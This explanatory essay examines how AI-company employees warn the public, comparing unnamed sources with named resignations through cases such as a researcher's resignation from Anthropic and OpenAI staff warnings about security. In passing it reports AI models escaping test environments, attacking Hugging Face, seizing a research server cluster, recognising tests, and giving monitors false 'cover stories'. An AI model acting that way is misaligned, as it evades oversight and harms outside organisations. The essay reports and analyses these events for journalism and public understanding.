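# Unnamed insiders and public resignations in reporting on AI companies

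## How AI company employees reach the public

Some employees of AI companies come to believe that their employer is acting dangerously. They may have seen managers cut a safety test short, or sent a security warning that nobody acted on. Those who have changed nothing from inside and want the public to know have two main options. They can talk to a reporter who keeps their name out of the story, or they can speak openly by resigning and giving reasons, signing a letter, or posting under their own name while staying in the job.

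In September 2026, there were prominent cases of both a public resignation and unnamed insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned and explained why on the social network X. His post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills published *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Coxon for the news site Axios. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whom it did not name, had told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives continued anyway, and months later OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

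### The terms of the conversation

A reporter and a source agree on how much of their conversation the reporter may print and how the story will describe the source. The Associated Press (2024), a global news agency, defines the usual terms of these agreements for its staff.

*On the record* means the reporter may use everything the speaker says and quote them by name. Coxon spoke to Axios on the record, so readers saw "I left before any of my equity vested" attributed to Coxon and could look up who Coxon was.

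*On background* means that the reporter may use the speaker's words but may describe the speaker only in general terms, which the two of them negotiate. The OpenAI story attributed its account to "the workers, who were not authorized to speak publicly on sensitive matters". The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced the passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). A Washington Post story of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted, attributed its account of the hurried testing of OpenAI's model GPT-4o to "three people familiar with the matter" who feared retaliation.

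*Off the record* means that the reporter may not publish the information. The reporter can still try to verify it elsewhere, as the News Literacy Project notes in *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*. Suppose an engineer says off the record that the company cut a test from four weeks to one. If the reporter then gets the test schedule from somebody else, the story might cite "a schedule that this newspaper reviewed" without mentioning the engineer. The Associated Press also recognises *deep background*, which lets the reporter publish the information but not attribute it to anyone, even an unnamed official.

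Journalists define terms such as "on background" differently. Media Helping Media, in *Interviewing off the record*, tells reporters that they may not directly quote what they hear on background, whereas the Associated Press lets reporters and sources negotiate the conditions. An engineer who assumes the stricter meaning could find herself quoted directly, and colleagues might recognise her phrasing. The San Francisco Chronicle concedes in its policy on sources that the terms are "not universally understood by journalists, much less by laypeople". Associated Press reporters also assume that an interview is on the record unless the source sets conditions at the start, so an employee who asks for protection at the end may have asked too late.

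Descriptions of unnamed sources also vary in how informative they are. iMediaEthics reported in *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy* that the New York Times editor Philip Corbett complained to staff that phrases such as "not authorized to speak" usually state the obvious. He wanted a concrete reason, such as that the company has threatened to fire workers who talk to the press. By that standard, the attribution in the Times's own OpenAI story is weak, and the Post's "for fear of retaliation" is a little better. The OpenAI story is stronger because the reporters had seen the emails.

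### Who knows the name

An unnamed source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but the published story withholds. The editor, the employer or a regulator may still know the name, so an employee weighing the risk has to consider each of them separately.

Normally at least two people at a newspaper know who an unnamed source is. News Literacy Matters, a City University of New York site, points out that the public tends to assume otherwise. Associated Press rules require the reporter's manager to know the source's identity, and the New York Times requires the same of at least one editor. Senior editors at the American broadcaster NPR ask whether would-be sources are who they say they are, according to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025). *Using Confidential Sources*, from the broadcast journalists' association RTDNA, advises reporters to tell sources in advance that they may have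 to identify them to colleagues. An employee who talks on background is therefore trusting a few people in a newsroom to keep their identity secret.

NPR lets some sources appear under a first name, a middle name or an initial, but never under an invented name.

Employers vary in how much they know about unnamed sources. In the OpenAI case, the two employees had written to executives, and the executives had answered. Anyone at the company who remembered that exchange could presumably guess who had spoken to the newspaper, because so few people could have supplied the information. The Washington Post quoted three worried insiders, but also a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses models for catastrophic risks. This person also spoke on condition of anonymity but largely defended the company, saying that one week of testing had been enough, even if the timing was "squeezed".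 OpenAI very probably knew about that conversation, so readers who assume that every unnamed employee is a whistleblower will sometimes be wrong.

An internal hotline hides the caller's identity from the employer without informing the public. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024 when it responded to an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. In that letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had asked for more than an internal hotline. They wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. An employee can contact a regulator anonymously, or give their name to the regulator and nobody else.

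An unsigned text whose author nobody has checked differs from all of these. In November 2023, the week OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk shared a link to a letter from "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees". Its writers accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of deceit and manipulation. Gizmodo found no evidence that the letter was real and warned that it might be a hoax, but noted that its details were oddly specific. The person who had reposted it on the code-sharing site GitHub told Gizmodo they didn't know whether it was authentic. People call both this letter and the OpenAI security story "anonymous", but readers of the security story could rely on reporters who knew who the two employees were and had read their emails.

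### Naming and leaving are separate decisions

AI company employees who speak to the public decide whether to give their names and whether to stay at the company. There are examples of all four combinations.

| | Still at the company | Has left the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic (2026) |
| **Unnamed** | Two OpenAI employees who warned executives (2026) | Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter as "Anonymous" |

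Hubinger is an example of the least familiar kind of case, an employee who criticises their current employer under their own name. At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

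The right-hand column includes people who were fired. In October 2026 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang criticised OpenAI by name after it fired them. They told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Unlike a resignation, a dismissal does not show that somebody was willing to give up a job over the matter, and it leaves the public with a dispute about why the person left.

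Most unnamed sources still work at the company, while most named critics have left. In the 2024 letter, six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. The usual comparison, between someone like Coxon and someone like the two OpenAI employees, therefore involves differences in both naming and employment. If Coxon persuaded more people, the reason could equally be the name or the resignation, which came two months before Coxon's Anthropic shares would have vested. Comparing Hubinger with an unnamed colleague who still works at Anthropic and makes the same claim would isolate the effect of a name, and comparing Hubinger with Coxon would isolate the effect of leaving.

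Unnamed and named sources also tend to say different things. The Associated Press accepts unnamed sources for information but not for opinion or speculation, which pushes them towards describing particular events. The OpenAI employees, for example, described emails they had sent and the answer they got. Named critics can also give opinions and speculate. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but warned about where the pressure to race would lead. A reader might well find one of these messages more alarming than the other because of its content, whether or not the source was named.

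### Why AI reporting leans on insiders

Anyone can try a released chatbot, but AI companies run their strongest models internally before outsiders can use them, and never release some of them. In November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, staff at both companies feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Journalists could not examine the models themselves.

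Outsiders cannot see test results either. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the public learned only from insiders that testers had squeezed the safety evaluations into a single week and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One of the insiders told the Washington Post, in the story that the Sun Journal carried, "We basically failed at the process." Disputes between staff and managers are even harder to see from outside. Nobody had reported the email exchange about OpenAI's security until the two employees spoke, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

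Companies disclose some of this themselves, but they choose how much. In its public report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that a group of its AI agents had later taken control of an entire cluster of the company's research servers. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (2026) that outsiders still do not know what that meant in practice because OpenAI will not say. Another detail came from the news agency Reuters, which reported that the agent that hacked Hugging Face had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, as Moon relayed in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (2026).

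Hilton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signers had an interest in making this claim because they were arguing for their own freedom to speak, but the incidents of 2026 bear out what they said about how much stays inside the companies. Readers can therefore seldom check an insider's statement against anything public, and have to judge it largely by who is speaking and who has vouched for the speaker.

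### Three positions and four questions

People who agree that the public should hear from insiders disagree about how, and their views come down to three positions.

One position favours speaking under one's own name and, in its strongest form, a named defection, meaning a public break with the employer, usually a resignation with stated reasons. Its supporters hold that when most people cannot see a danger for themselves, a warning about it needs to come from someone the public can question and hold to account. A second position favours reporting that protects the source's name. Its supporters hold that the information is what matters, that an employee who stays in the job can keep supplying it, and that reporters and editors do the checking that readers cannot. A third position rejects this choice as too stark and favours combining the two, as in a letter that some people sign by name and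 others anonymously, or a source who begins on background and goes public later.

Four questions divide these positions.

- **Belief.** Do readers believe a story less when its source has no name? If they hardly do, the case for going public loses much of its force.
- **Opinion.** Does either form change what the public thinks about AI? A story can be widely believed and still leave people's views where they were.
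- **Policy.** Which form has moved legislators and regulators? They may respond to a document or a witness that the public never notices.
- **Risk.** What does the source stand to lose? Withholding a name from readers protects an employee only as far as the employer cannot work it out, and a resignation gives up at once the job that the unnamed source is trying to keep.

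## The case for speaking under one's own name

Outsiders can seldom check an insider's warning, so they have to decide how far to trust the insider. Supporters of speaking openly think a name helps because it makes the insider accountable. Readers can look up what the person did at the company, and reporters and legislators can question them. The person also faces consequences for mistakes. Colleagues can see exactly who has claimed what and say publicly whether it is true.

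All four claims are open to doubt. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test of them because many people spent the following weeks checking, endorsing and attacking what he said.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced on the evening of 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had never spoken publicly about his fears before, and according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the announcement was his first post on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives the day as Monday, but 8 September was a Tuesday, and *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives Tuesday.

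Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text before its developers train it to behave as they want. He had done this work for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) also places him on Anthropic's pretraining team. He was not a safety researcher, so he presumably knew less firsthand about the companies' safety work than a member of a safety team would, but nobody could say that raising alarms had been part of his job.

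The announcement was seven posts long. In the first, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and self-improving means that AI systems would build their successors. In the second, he warned that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. In the third, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

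The fourth post addressed why these people keep building it. Coxon wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, quotes the fifth and sixth posts. In the fifth, Coxon argued that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). In the sixth, he argued that a remedy might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Stanciuc summarised his argument as saying that the companies' safety research is inadequate to the pressure they are under. Coxon did not allege that either company's research was fake. He urged other staff to rethink their work and said he was leaving the industry.

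The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. By 10 September a reporter at Fortune (2026) put the count at over 150 million views, and paddo recorded 169 million on 13 September. The last figure is one blogger's reading of the counter, but it is in line with the earlier ones.

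### Readers can check who is speaking

When a newspaper attributes a claim to "a person familiar with the matter", readers cannot tell whether that person ran the tests or only heard about them. Because Coxon was named, readers could find out a good deal about Coxon, and hostile ones did so quickly. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

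One doubt was about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had been there four months, so he had spent most of the three years mentioned in his first post at OpenAI. Others gave a shorter time. paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and mentions critics who said six weeks. Even by Coxon's own account, what he wrote about the culture at Anthropic was based on only four months there.

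A second doubt was about publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post appeared, according to paddo, and three accounts that deal with AI policy shared the post within a quarter of an hour. On the same day Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI for years, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that Coxon had arranged the Journal story in advance and had probably asked safety advocates to spread the word. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice. He also judged that Coxon was sincere and that nobody had foreseen how far the posts would spread. Lambert's assessment seems right. People who resign to warn the public want the public to hear them, and an arrangement with a newspaper does not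 affect whether the warning is correct.

The third doubt was that the warning was an advertisement. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had expected the charge and wrote in the third post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He gave Mills a better answer: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had given up his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which a critic could cite as a motive, but he had just called OpenAI irresponsible and raised the possibility of a ban on improving its models, which was unlikely to increase the value of that equity.

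A serious drawback of all this checking is that people end up discussing the speaker. Lambert complained that several factions had made Coxon a scapegoat based on his account's metadata and personal details. Coxon's warning about two of the most powerful companies in the world had become, in part, an argument about his start date. Critics have no such details to attack when a source is unnamed, so the claim itself may get a fairer hearing.

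But some of what the critics found was worth knowing. If Coxon had spoken on background and a newspaper had attributed his views to "an Anthropic researcher", the description would have been accurate but would have hidden that he had been there for only four months. The editor might have known this and allowed for it, but readers could not have. Because they knew his name, readers could put more weight on what he said about OpenAI and less on what he said about Anthropic.

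### A named person pays for mistakes

Sources who speak under their own names have probably been careful, the argument goes, because they accept that any error will be attached to their names for years. An unnamed source who misleads a reporter may lose that reporter's trust, but the public never learns whom to distrust next time.

Using one's own name is a poor check on forecasts. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and nobody can show before then that he was wrong to worry. Even in 2030, human survival would not refute a claim about what could have happened. The rewards for an alarming prediction, such as interviews and followers, come much sooner. Coxon also faced a smaller professional penalty than usual, since he said he did not intend to work in the industry again.

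People who speak under their own names can be held accountable for claims about the past, as Coxon has been. In late September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, had been booking his interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. The site's summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, adds that the firm had booked Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If the report about Coxon's interviews is true, he made a false statement about his own campaign, and people can fairly hold it against him when he next describes something that only he saw.

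The people who told Pirate Wires about the firm did not give their names. Readers can examine Coxon's record but not theirs, and cannot tell whether they are rivals, former clients or disinterested witnesses. The episode therefore supports the argument for names in two ways, although it has little to do with whether Coxon was right about AI.

### Others can question a named person

Coxon's posts gave his view in his own words and left out what he chose not to share. His interview with Mills the next day filled some of the gaps. It revealed how long he had been at Anthropic, and that he feared the company would cut corners on safety but had not seen it do so. He also described what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. He said that the models now know when someone is testing them, and that people who work with them see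 this every day.

The admission about safety is the most useful thing in the interview, and it weakens his case. Coxon hadn't watched Anthropic skip a test, though anyone who had read only that "neither company is acting responsibly" might have assumed he had. The public knows this because a reporter could talk to him and print the answer under his name. He also spoke to WIRED, as Gonzales (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

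Reporters question unnamed sources too, sometimes far more thoroughly than named ones. A newspaper preparing a story from unnamed employees may go back to them many times and ask for documents, whereas a celebrity whistleblower can pick friendly interviewers. People who give their names also don't have to answer questions. Coxon did not respond when the Associated Press asked him for comment. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter, received invitations from podcasts and news programmes. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the aim had only been to say goodbye "before entering a period of quiet".

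More people can question a source who is named. Only the newsroom that knows an unnamed source can press them, and it has an interest in its own story holding up. Anyone can put a question to Coxon, including people who think he is wrong, and the public can notice if he avoids it. A congressional committee can ask or compel him to testify, which it cannot do with someone it cannot identify. This advantage depends on the source being willing to talk, since someone who resigns publicly and then goes silent gives readers little more than a name to look up.

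### Colleagues can confirm or deny the account

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

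Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, followed about five hours later with a thread that Nolan describes. Marks said he was speaking for himself and not the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", but this fell short of agreeing with Coxon.

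The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, noted that former employees had made such claims before and found these replies from current staff more shocking. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and could have said that a man who had been there four months had misunderstood the company, but they said the opposite.

They could confirm only some of Coxon's claims. Both are good witnesses to what their colleagues believe, and Hubinger is also a good witness to whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, since making one would fall largely to people like him. But Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, though not an unusual one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10%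 when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's number covers only the next ten years, however, and agreement among experts about a forecast is much weaker evidence than agreement about something they have seen.

Lambert gives a reason to discount the agreement further. He thinks people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of how fast the technology is moving. If so, the judgments of Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton are not independent, because the four have heard the same arguments from the same people, and Anthropic may well attract employees who were already worried. Lambert thinks extinction is so unlikely that it is not worth discussing.

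This is a serious objection to treating the replies as evidence that AI will kill people, but not to the narrower claim that the people building AI fear it might. Insiders are the best possible witnesses to that fear. Coxon had also claimed that the companies' leaders played down their fears in public. The replies supported his claim, and each one also put on the record a fear that outsiders had mostly had to infer. According to paddo, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it once they see others doing so.

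Hubinger could also have posted that an article quoting an unnamed colleague was correct. But he might have hesitated to encourage a hunt for the colleague, and he could not have been sure what the person had told the reporter beyond the few words in print. Coxon had already taken the risk of being identified, and anyone could quote and endorse Coxon's own sentences.

Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, as paddo reported. The day before, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that, according to paddo, opens with two of Coxon's concerns, AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also did not think a private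 company should be making these decisions, whereas in the essay Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch. A named critic can get a public answer from the head of the company, which most leaks do not, though the company may agree about the danger and still continue its work.

### Earlier resignations that travelled less far

Others had spoken out under their own names before Coxon, but Coxon was the first to make people listen, so a name alone is not enough. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In another part of the announcement, quoted by The American Bazaar, Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over its core priorities. The letter from Sharma, a member of Anthropic's safeguards team, followed in February 2026.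 That same month, the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and objected in a New York Times essay to the advertisements it was introducing in ChatGPT.

| | Work at the company | Main complaint | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan Leike**, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety research | Products had taken priority over safety | 6.1 million |
| **Mrinank Sharma**, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards | The world is "in peril" from several connected crises | About 1 million |
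| **Jacob Coxon**, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | Both companies are racing towards a technology that could kill everyone | Over 150 million |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg. Sharma's covers only the first 48 hours, but Coxon's posts passed 100 million in less time.

Seniority cannot explain the gap, because Leike was far more senior than Coxon and knew OpenAI's safety work from the inside. Specificity explains at most some of it. Sharma's letter was vague. Gizmodo noted that he did not name the perils he had in mind and that a footnote referred readers to a book about a "meta-crisis", while Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called the warning cryptic. But Leike made a definite accusation about one company's priorities and still reached only a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Coxon may have gained more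 from being blunt than from being specific, since anyone can understand "kill us all".

Warnings of catastrophe had also become routine among people changing jobs. When Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, he wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" in an announcement quoted by VKTR. Leike also went on to lead safety research at a competitor, Anthropic. A reader could take such a departure as an endorsement of one AI company over another, but Coxon condemned both of his employers and did not leave to join either.

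Timing probably mattered more. By the time Coxon resigned, people who had been unmoved by Leike had seen some of what he was worried about. Lichtenberg notes that in May 2024 hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and that polls turned against them only in February and March 2026. Over the following summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing development. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing journalists about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

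Replies from colleagues are the other plausible explanation for the post's spread. paddo thinks they explain it entirely, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. Hubinger's post came well before the count reached 100 million, early enough to have helped. But people are also more likely to answer a post that is already spreading, so the spread may have prompted some of the replies. Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly endorsed, so chance differences in timing or in who shares a post first can decide which of several similar messages spreads widely.

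Only one of these cases succeeded, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. But the comparison shows that giving a name is not enough, since everyone in the table gave one. Coxon's admirers should also accept Lichtenberg's conclusion that a cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the size of the audience is not in itself evidence that Coxon's claim was more credible than Sharma's.

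### What Coxon disclosed and what he judged

The thread was widely read but contained little inside information. Coxon reported that staff at both companies fear a catastrophe and that people at Anthropic keep building because they distrust everyone else. Marks and Hubinger have confirmed both reports. Coxon also said that leaders express this fear more freely in private than in public, a claim that still rests mainly on him, though Marks's remark about senior employees fits it. In the interview, Coxon added that he had seen models recognise tests and had not seen Anthropic cut corners. He cited no document or meeting and did not identify any of the executives.

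The rest of Coxon's post was opinion, and people with the same information disagree about it. He wrote that the companies are acting irresponsibly, that superhuman systems will arrive soon, that a private company should not make this decision and that a temporary ban might be necessary. The Fortune reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is a little unfair, since Coxon had mentioned a ban, but he had not said who should impose it or when it should end.

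The best argument for Coxon's having given his name is that his central message was an opinion, though one could also hold that against him. News organisations that follow the Associated Press's rule, under which unnamed sources may supply information but not opinion, could not have built a story on that message if he had withheld his name. The rule would have been right in his case, because the opinion that Anthropic is gambling with people's lives is worth very little from a stranger, and worth more from someone who spent three years building these models, gave up the work over it and will take questions. An email or a test schedule, however, is just as informative whoever hands it over. The two OpenAI employees had emails, so readers did not need their names to learn that executives had received a warning and carried on.

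## The case for reporting that protects the source's name

People who favour protecting names point out that the employees who know most about what an AI company is doing now still work there, and few of them will disclose it under their own names. Since 2023 reporters have got several important stories about AI companies by agreeing to withhold names, most clearly one about OpenAI's contracts. The practice has also produced at least one story that people still dispute three years later.

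### What current employees know

Someone who leaves an AI company stops learning about it from the inside. Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, could describe Anthropic up to then but could not have witnessed any tests it ran later. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the newest internal models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a false "cover story". Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

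This advantage matters less for past events, which a former employee can describe just as well. Also, not everyone inside a company knows what it is doing. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for staff, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. A reporter therefore needs somebody who ran the test or sat in the meeting, and there may be only a few such people.

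### Why few of them give their names

When several senior people left OpenAI in May 2024, hardly any explained why. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that people were speculating "because no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Piper had found an exit agreement under which leavers could lose a fortune for criticising the company. Current employees who talk can lose their jobs. Three lost theirs at OpenAI in October 2026, although they and the company disagree about the reason.

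By then, however, some AI researchers were openly criticising their employers without being punished. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described scientists whose skills are so scarce that the most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Their companies let them argue about AI on X with few restrictions. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, which it had previously resisted.

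So some AI employees now speak under their own names, but most of what they say openly is opinion about how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. Hubinger, for instance, agreed with Coxon in public without releasing any test results. Employees have more to fear from disclosing confidential facts, and OpenAI said it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. A junior tester also has much less bargaining power than a famous researcher. Reporters need confidential facts from insiders more than they need opinions, so the case for protecting names depends only on employees being afraid to disclose those facts openly.

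### How a newsroom checks an unnamed source

Suppose an engineer tells an Associated Press reporter that her company cut a safety test from four weeks to one, and asks the reporter not to name her.

The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) allows a reporter to use what she said only if it is information vital to the story, it is unavailable without a promise of anonymity, and she is reliable and in a position to know it directly. The length of a test counts as information. If the company had published its test dates, the reporter would have to use those instead. The direct-knowledge requirement excludes the most sources. An engineer who ran the test meets it, but one who only heard about the test does not, though that engineer may know who ran it.

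A manager then has to vet and approve the material before the reporter sends the story to the editing desk. This brings in someone who has not spent weeks winning the engineer's trust.

The Associated Press's standards guidance normally also requires a second source, independent of the first. Reporters should hold the story while they look for one. The agency makes rare exceptions for authoritative figures whose accounts are so detailed that nobody could doubt their accuracy. An engineer probably wouldn't qualify, but the head of testing might. The reporter must also try hard to get the company's response, and must ask the engineer at the end of the interview whether she will put any of it on the record.

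The published story has to explain why the source wanted anonymity and describe her well enough to show that she is credible. Reporters may not attribute a claim to just "a source". They must also describe her motive where it is relevant and, if the story depends on documents, say as far as possible how the reporters got the documents. An attribution such as "an engineer who worked on the test and feared losing her job" shows readers how she knows and why she wants anonymity, but it also helps her employer guess who she is.

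Other newsrooms have similar rules. The San Francisco Chronicle requires its writers to press confidential sources to agree to be named, and RTDNA advises broadcasters to use such sources only for stories of "overwhelming public concern". Nearly a quarter of the editors in a survey of 419 American news outlets had banned the use of confidential sources altogether, according to Poynter (2005).

Reporters do not always follow their newspapers' rules on anonymity. *Anonymous Sources* (Purvis, 2015) collects decades of complaints from the papers' own in-house critics. One of them, Andrew Alexander of The Washington Post, wrote in 2010 that the paper granted anonymity "at the drop of a hat". The phrase "spoke on condition of anonymity" was appearing in an average of 71 Post stories a month. Enforcement seems to help. Journalism students at Columbia University compared issues of The New York Times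 from before and after it tightened its policy, and found that about half as many articles relied on unnamed sources afterward.

Many of these complaints concerned trivial quotations in political coverage, which editors probably check less carefully than a major investigation. They still weaken the supporters' argument that editors can check unnamed sources for readers, because readers cannot see how well the editors did it.

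### When three sources count as one

The rule that sources must be independent matters more than it may appear to, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows why.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company skipped a safety test. Suppose also that each source is three times as likely to report a skipped test when the company skipped it as when it did not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by three for each independent source who reports it.

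| What the reporter has | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Two independent sources | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent sources | 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three people repeating one memo | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Sources are independent in this sense if they would not all make the same mistake. Three people who each noticed for themselves that the test never took place are independent. But if all three read about it in the same memo, the reporter has only one observation, and all three are wrong if the memo's author was wrong.

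It also depends on what the story claims. The same three people could independently confirm that the memo exists and that executives received it. A careful reporter would then write that an employee warned executives that the company had skipped a test, but would not state as fact that it had.

The number of sources in a story can therefore mislead. If the two dozen people behind the Axios report on unreleased models were independent, and each was as informative as the sources in the table, readers should multiply their odds by more than 280 billion, and nobody should be that confident. Colleagues see the same test results and discuss them, so their agreement that the models are too dangerous is far weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

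### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper's reporting on OpenAI in May 2024 is the best example of documents making it unnecessary to name sources. The first story, published on 17 May, described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Its non-disparagement clause barred them for life from criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which might be worth millions of dollars.

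Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Vox published a second story with the documents, which former employees had supplied. A letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. These papers gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to cancel the shares or stop former employees from selling them. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but the documents made his apology much harder to believe.

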